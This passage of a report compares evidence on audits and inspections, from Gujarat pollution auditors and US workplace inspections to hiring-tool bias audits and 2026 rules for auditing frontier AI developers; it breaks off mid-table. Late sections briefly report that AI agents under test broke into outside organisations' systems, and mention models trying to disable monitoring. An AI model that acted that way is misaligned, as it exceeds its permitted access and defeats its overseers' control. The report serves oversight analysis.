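The new system made auditors 81% less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, but it did not eliminate false reporting. For particulate matter, they still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the ordinary one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very high readings at plants under the ordinary system accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

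The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Only the dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, probably because the regulator rarely threatened or punished plants for small violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report and did not cut its pollution in response.

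Each year, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit report. Some were exempt or had closed, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the ordinary system were among those that avoided the audit. Anyone who judged the region only by the submitted reports would have missed these plants.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. The Gujarat government officially adopted it in January 2015, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Two years of results cannot show whether the system will keep auditors honest, and the researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with them.

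### Why the experiment cannot say which change mattered

Each plant under the new system received all four changes. To measure the effect of each change separately, the researchers would have needed to test all 16 combinations, with about 30 plants for each. They judged the sample too small for that.

They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor could keep the extra money and make up the readings. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, because plants could seek out lenient auditors. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid less than the measurements cost would still have a reason to skip them.

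Two results hint at the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the system declined through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers introduced them everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent back-check at one. This is tentative evidence that the risk of being caught matters even when the plant still pays the auditor.

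A government that copied only the random assignment might not get the same results. The experiment also does not show that auditors paid by their clients will inevitably be dishonest. In separate work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, which would give a few of them a reason to be honest even in the ordinary market.

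### Who pays the auditor in other industries

Less direct evidence from other markets supports the concern about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe buildings. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

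Nobody assigned these auditors at random or repeated their visits. A factory on its third audit may have fewer violations because it fixed those found earlier, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that do not. The researchers controlled for such differences statistically, but only where the data recorded them. Without back-checks, they also could not show which reports were accurate. The result on payment is more convincing because it agrees with the result from Gujarat, where researchers did have back-checks. At Brumadinho, too, the mining company paid the firm that declared its dam stable.

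The finding about repeat visits is harder to turn into a rule, because a new auditor has no personal ties to the factory but also knows less about it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment of more than one year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, as in finance. The client would still not choose the auditor.

American lawmakers have mostly left the basic arrangement alone. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Congress created a body to oversee auditors but did not require regular changes. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

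### Random checks and informed ones

While the audit experiment was running, the same researchers tested the more familiar remedy of increasing government inspections at Gujarat's plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants became only slightly more compliant.

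The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator targeted itself. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The researchers modelled how it chose its targets and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model because the experiment had no group of plants that received extra targeted inspections.

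Targeted inspections can find more violators than random ones. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme violators. Ten random inspections will find one of them on average, while ten inspections of suspected violators will find five if the regulator is right about half of its suspects. But the regulator will keep missing violators it does not suspect as long as it goes back to the same plants. That is a real problem in Gujarat, where the researchers found that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

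Random back-checks nevertheless seem to have worked well on auditors, perhaps because they serve a different purpose from extra inspections. They put every auditor at risk of being caught, including those nobody suspects, and a random sample is the only simple way to estimate the error rate across all reports. Extra inspections are meant to reduce pollution, and visiting a clean plant doesn't reduce any. A regulator with a fixed budget would probably do best to target most of its inspections at likely polluters and keep some random ones to find out what the targeting misses.

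Discretion also makes favouritism easier, a drawback that this experiment did not measure. The Gujarat regulator used its freedom to pursue the worst polluters, but another regulator might not.

### Workplace inspections and injuries in the United States

The best evidence that outside checks reduce harm comes from American workplaces. Researchers had argued for decades about whether safety inspections prevent injuries, but they could not settle the question with ordinary statistics. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes, so an inspection after such a year looks effective.

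Researchers could avoid both problems in California because its safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in hazardous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others that were eligible but not chosen. Each chosen workplace was paired with one in the same industry and part of the state, with as similar a number of employees as possible.

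Inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries, and their injury costs were 26% lower. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections eliminated jobs or closed businesses. Of the inspected firms, 4.4% did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others.

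The researchers counted injuries using insurance claims for injured workers. Employers also keep injury logs for the regulator, but inspectors often order them to keep better ones, so an effective inspection can make recorded injuries rise while real injuries fall. The same problem can arise for anyone who uses a company's own records to judge whether an audit worked.

The study covered single-site firms with at least ten employees, in dangerous industries, in one state. It did not measure whether the threat of inspection made other workplaces safer. If the threat did, the comparison understates the total benefit.

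#### A larger trial with a smaller effect

The same three researchers later studied a national inspection programme run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used a lottery to choose among workplaces with very high injury rates. Their sample was far larger, with 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, and they published their analysis plan in advance. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, reports that being chosen for an inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the following three years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and among those the reduction was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

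If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, so Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Over the following three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen, which would tend to make any effect look smaller.

The two studies differ in the regulator, the workplaces and the kind of injury they counted, so the federal trial is not an exact repeat. It is still a reason to expect a smaller effect than the California figures suggest. Small studies with clear results often overestimate an effect, because a weaker estimate from a study of that size would not have been clear. The 26% fall in injury costs in California might have meant that inspections mainly prevented serious injuries, but the federal trial counted only injuries that kept people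 off work and found a much smaller reduction.

Even a modest effect may justify the cost of an inspection. A federal inspection cost about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury avoided, if the estimate of 0.8 serious injuries avoided per inspection is right.

#### Inspecting a saw and auditing a safety programme

A workplace inspector can see that a saw has no guard, order the owner to fit one and fine the owner for breaking the rule. An auditor of the same workshop's safety programme might check only its policy on guards and its training records. Even an auditor who noticed the missing guard might only recommend fitting one.

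The California and federal studies compared legally enforceable inspections with no inspection. They did not test audits of procedures, so they cannot show that such audits would reduce injuries by 9%, 3% or any other amount. Levine lists several ways an inspection might have reduced injuries: the owner fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety. An audit of procedures could also teach the owner something or draw attention to safety, but it is less likely to get a violation fixed.

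The studies count against the most sceptical theories of safety rules. If the rules had little to do with real hazards, enforcing them would not have reduced injuries. Levine draws the same conclusion about California's regulations, but only for those that employers obeyed because of the inspections. Neither study measured the danger in workplaces that passed, so neither shows how much a clean inspection should reassure a worker.

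### Accredited hospitals and the week of the inspection

American hospitals must meet federal conditions to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. They can show that they meet them by passing a state agency's inspection or by paying a private body, usually the Joint Commission, to accredit them. Accreditors examine both procedures and patient care.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 4.2 million older patients at about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of those at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at hospitals that state agencies inspected. The difference was not statistically significant under the strict threshold the researchers had set beforehand. For six kinds of surgery, the death rate was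 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted a slightly smaller share of medical patients, 22.4% compared with 23.2%.

Someone choosing between two hospitals would therefore learn very little from the accreditation certificate. The study does not show that accreditation is useless, because the other hospitals also had to pass an inspection, and both systems may work about equally well. Hospitals also choose between accreditation and state inspection, and those that choose state inspection tend to be small and rural. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients and hospitals, but one group's patients may still have been sicker in ways that the records did not capture.

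The Joint Commission's hospital inspectors arrive unannounced and stay for most of a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspections with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Comparing hospitals with themselves avoided most of the bias from differences between hospitals. The 30-day death rate was 7.03% in inspection weeks and 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the rate was 0.12 percentage points lower during inspections, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

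The inspectors had no time to change a hospital's equipment or staffing, so the most likely explanation is that people took more care while someone was watching. It is unclear how this saved lives, since the researchers found no significant change in the safety problems they examined, such as hospital infections. The effect is small, and estimates ranged from almost nothing to about twice the average figure. But if it is real, inspectors see a slightly safer hospital than patients usually get, and the improvement fades within weeks.

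### From common injuries to rare disasters

The strongest experiments show that checks can change behaviour when someone looks at the actual hazard and has the power to act on it. In Gujarat, honest reports made a difference only at plants that had reason to fear the regulator. The American workplace inspections could also lead to penalties. The hospital results fit this pattern less well, because hospitals seem to have improved during the visit itself, before anyone had imposed a penalty.

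Extra random inspections did little in Gujarat but appear to have reduced injuries in the United States. One possible reason is that the American lotteries drew only from hazardous industries or sites with high injury rates, so the regulator had already targeted riskier workplaces. Another is that employers pay for injuries through insurance and lost work, so they may want to fix a hazard once they know about it. A polluting plant, by contrast, saves money by leaving its wastewater dirty, and most of the harm falls on other people. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

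The California results suggest that the effect lasts for years, but the hospital results suggest that it lasts for weeks. This may be because a guard on a saw stays in place after the inspector leaves, while staff on a ward stop paying extra attention. If so, findings that lead to physical changes should have longer effects than those that only remind people to be careful.

None of these studies measured a rare disaster, and an experiment that did would have to be very large. Suppose one bridge in 10,000 collapses each year and a better audit would halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to observe about 65 to 70 collapses in total. That would take roughly 900,000 bridge-years, such as 30,000 bridges observed for 30 years, with half of them under the better audit throughout.

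Researchers therefore count more common events, such as cuts and falls, and hope that their rate rises and falls with the risk of rarer disasters. Sometimes it will, because an owner who fixes small hazards promptly may also fix large ones. But a guard on a saw does not stop a tank in the next building from corroding, and a plant could have fewer injuries every year while the tank gets thinner. The 9.4% fall in injuries in California is good evidence about the kinds of injuries that hazardous workplaces have every year, but much weaker evidence about explosions.

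The evidence on auditors' honesty transfers better, because honesty can be measured without waiting for a disaster. Duflo and colleagues needed only a second reading from the same chimney. A regulator of dams could likewise pay independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of stability calculations, and a regulator of pipelines could dig up a random sample of pipes to compare with the operator's database. Either check would show within a year or two how many unsafe structures were passing, except where the second team could not recognise the danger either, as with the fatigue cracks that all 30 bridge inspectors missed.

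## How AI developers are audited in 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, largely decide how much access outsiders get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers that allow more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a reason to want more access.

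### Four things called an audit

People use the word "audit" for at least four checks on an AI developer. One is certification of a management system, meaning the developer's policies, division of responsibilities and routine for assessing risks. The main international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The developer hires the certifier, and the certificate covers how the developer organises its work, not whether a particular model is safe.

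A compliance review compares what a developer does with what it has promised. California requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. A reviewer can look for records showing that the promised tests took place and that the right people approved a model's release.

Outsiders also test the models themselves, typically by analysing their responses to a series of questions or scenarios, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. This is the closest equivalent to inspecting a bridge, but a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model will behave in other settings.

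Timing is another weakness. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. Apollo tests models for developers and is preparing to embed evaluators within them, so it stands to gain from the paper's argument, but the point about timing doesn't depend on Apollo's motives.

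An investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators can explain a failure in detail but, as with burst pipelines, cannot show how often similar failures occur.

| Check | Main question | What it leaves open |
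|---|---|---|
| Certification | Does the company have an organised way of managing AI risks? | Whether its models are safe |
| Compliance review | Did the company do what its policy promises? | Whether the policy promises enough and the safeguards work |
| Model test | How did this version behave in these tests? | How it behaves elsewhere, and how later versions behave |
| Investigation | What went wrong? | How often similar failures go unnoticed |

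### New York City's law on hiring tools

The new audit rules for frontier developers have no track record yet, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools.

The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio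 of 0.3 could comply by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily job seekers could find these audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

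The 95% of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one might need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' follow-up questions said it did not. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted no audit has broken the law.

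New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

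The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Complaints also often failed to reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never got through to it. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would at least let officials see the software as well as read a report about it.

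### What a lawful bias audit can leave out

Better enforcement would produce more complete audits, but even a complete one may reveal little about discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. A few of the problems in these audits seemed to come from breaches of the rules, but many others were compatible with them.

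Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may not reflect hiring at the company that posted it. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from that company. If too little real data exists, auditors can use "test data", as they did in 16% of the reports. In some cases they generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those audits could not show how the tool treats real applicants.

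The required statistic may also not reflect how employers use the scores. For tools that score applicants, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. But an employer may interview only the top 5%. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone in the top 5% is a man.

Missing information is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

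*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the example above, 40 of 100 women advanced. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The audit would still report an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's actual selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2.

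By this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Even without this correction, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine such ratios among 386. These results are compatible because one low ratio is enough to count an audit towards the 53%, even if the audit contains dozens of ratios, and because the later sample was much larger.

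Published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by Local Law 144 and then declined to post the audit. A low ratio can help someone sue the employer for discrimination, while the fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to keep them private, much as operators of especially dirty plants in Gujarat seem to have avoided the environmental audit.

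Even so, companies advertise good results. One software vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

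### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own policy

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that leading developers must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

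Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers all the developer's duties under the Act and the internal controls for meeting them. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini mention only the duties concerning the framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says auditors will also examine the risks models pose and the measures taken against those risks. In most of these accounts, the audit mainly tests whether the developer followed its own policy.

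The auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Pennsylvania's bridge inspection programme met a similarly worded standard in the years before the Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor can confirm from the records that staff ran the test before each release. But if the test is too easy, or the testers are bad at drawing out what the model knows, a dangerous model could pass even though the developer kept its promise. Skadden reports that auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so a good one might notice the weak test. Whether the auditor would have to report it depends on the wording of the promise.

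The developer hires and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, says that payment may not depend on the results and that auditor and developer may have no other financial interest in each other. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

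Illinois is more demanding about access. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The public will see much less, since the developer need only post a "high-level summary" of the audit report on its website within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

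California adopted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a frontier developer undergo an audit.

From 2029, the first law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits mostly concern adherence. The state will publish a register of auditors, with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

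AB 1405 requires auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. Under such a rule, the auditors who relied on PG&E's pipeline database might have had to write that nobody had compared it with the pipe. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The company may pay the auditor a reasonable fee. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

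The second law creates a special status for auditors who can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set the criteria for these "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. Their work would address the safety of the system more directly than a compliance audit does, but the law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A developer that does may choose the organisation and pay it at market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the results. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but need not report what it found at any company.

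*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation. It is weaker than McNerney's earlier proposals. Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state write standards for assessing AI systems, but the final text does not include this task. As late as July 2026, the analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) gave the bill's subject as "artificial intelligence safety standards".

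Lawmakers also dropped a more troubling provision from an early version of the law. It would have required courts in injury lawsuits to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This could have given a clean audit more legal weight than its value as evidence justified. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it.

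### New York State, the European Union and the White House

New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 without the requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits of frontier developers.

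Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from a developer. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can request technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts, whom the developer does not choose. However, Article 92 does not require the Commission to evaluate every model each year or to publish the results.

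The American federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, a White House accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it remained unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and to whom they would report.

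| Rule | What it tests | Who picks and pays the auditor | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's selection rates by sex and race | The employer | Summary of the statistics |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Mainly adherence to the developer's own framework | The developer | High-level summary |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Risks of the AI system, if a company volunteers | The company, which can choose a state-designated auditor | None required |
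| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Usually the company | None required |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No independent audit | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Legal compliance and, if the Commission decides, the model itself | The Commission picks any outside experts | No duty in Article 92 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company's safety practices | The company picks, and funding is unsettled | Unsettled |

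### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than these American rules require. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. An evaluator with such access could follow a model through training and internal use instead of receiving a finished version shortly before release.

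More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier developer to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise. They say the evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on what they find.

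Control over publication soon became the main dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, based partly on unnamed sources, reports that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. But readers may need to know how a company built a model to judge the model's risks. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

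Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

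On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It had previously named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture sells many services, so whether it meets the open letter's conditions depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

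OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for much less. Mowshowitz acknowledges that this first phase may lead to fuller access.

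Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

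### The case for starting with compliance

Engineers can compare a bridge's risk of collapse after a ship collision with a published limit, but developers, evaluators and governments have not agreed on anything similar for auditors to use with AI models. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. If a law required proof that a model is safe, each auditor would have to invent a test, and developers could choose the auditor with the easiest one. Even AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist.

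Auditors can already check whether a developer keeps its promises. If a developer says that it tests every model before release, an auditor can compare the list of releases with the dates of the tests. A failed audit would be informative even if a passed one was not, because a company that skips tests it chose for itself may well be careless in other ways. Compliance audits would also give outsiders regular access to internal records and let auditors practice before they attempt harder audits. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits, but their proposal still includes checking a company's claims and whether it follows its own policies.

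Some promises are also about whether a safeguard works. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove developers' safety claims and publicly report the outcome. If a developer claimed that its monitoring system would catch a model trying to disable it, an evaluator could stage such attempts and count how many the system caught. That would test operating effectiveness without waiting for an industry standard.

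The main drawback is that developers write the policies they are audited against. If a company faces consequences for breaking a promise but not for omitting it, the company has a reason to promise less, or to replace "we will test every model before staff use it" with "we will test models as appropriate". Illinois could then report better compliance every year while developers' commitments weakened. Researchers can check for this by counting the specific, testable promises in each developer's framework before the audits begin in 2028 and again a few years later.

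## What an audit of an AI developer would need to capture

An auditor who counted the testable promises in a developer's framework could tell whether its commitments had weakened, but not whether its safeguards work. During tests by OpenAI and Anthropic between January and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into other organisations' computer systems, although both companies had intended to keep the agents off the internet. The failures of bridges, pipelines and factory audits suggest what an auditor should examine at such companies, and the 2026 incidents help show whether that examination would have found the danger.

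### From pipes and bridges to AI models

PG&E's database described a seamless pipe that did not exist. An auditor of an AI developer would therefore have to examine systems as they actually run, including those that only staff and contractors use. Anthropic, for example, had filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A description of the filters that was accurate for the public product could still have been wrong for those conversations.

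Test environments can also differ greatly from the public product. In preliminary experiments after its July incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A model's good behaviour in the product is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well in a test.

The owner of the Key Bridge broke no rule by failing to calculate the risk from ships. To catch similar omissions, an auditor of an AI developer would need a list of hazards written by someone other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence. In their comparison, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI cover the first two only partly and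 leave out the last. Even a good list will have gaps. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never deliberately tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

At San Bruno, a pressure test would probably have exposed the weak seam even though the records were wrong. The equivalent test for an AI safeguard is to repeatedly attempt what the safeguard should prevent and count how many attempts succeed.

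An audit also needs to show whether people acted on the problems they found. An inspector at Davis-Besse saw rust two years before workers found the cavity, and EPA reviewers left 81% of the problems they described out of the tracking system. An auditor therefore needs the original alerts as well as the official findings, with a record of who closed each one and why. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use for longer.

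An auditor would need to know what the developer has changed since the last audit. Target suffered its data breach two months after obtaining a security certificate, and an AI system can change faster than a retailer's network. The auditor would also need to be independent of the developer. In Gujarat, when industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors passed most violations.

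### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | Typical access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
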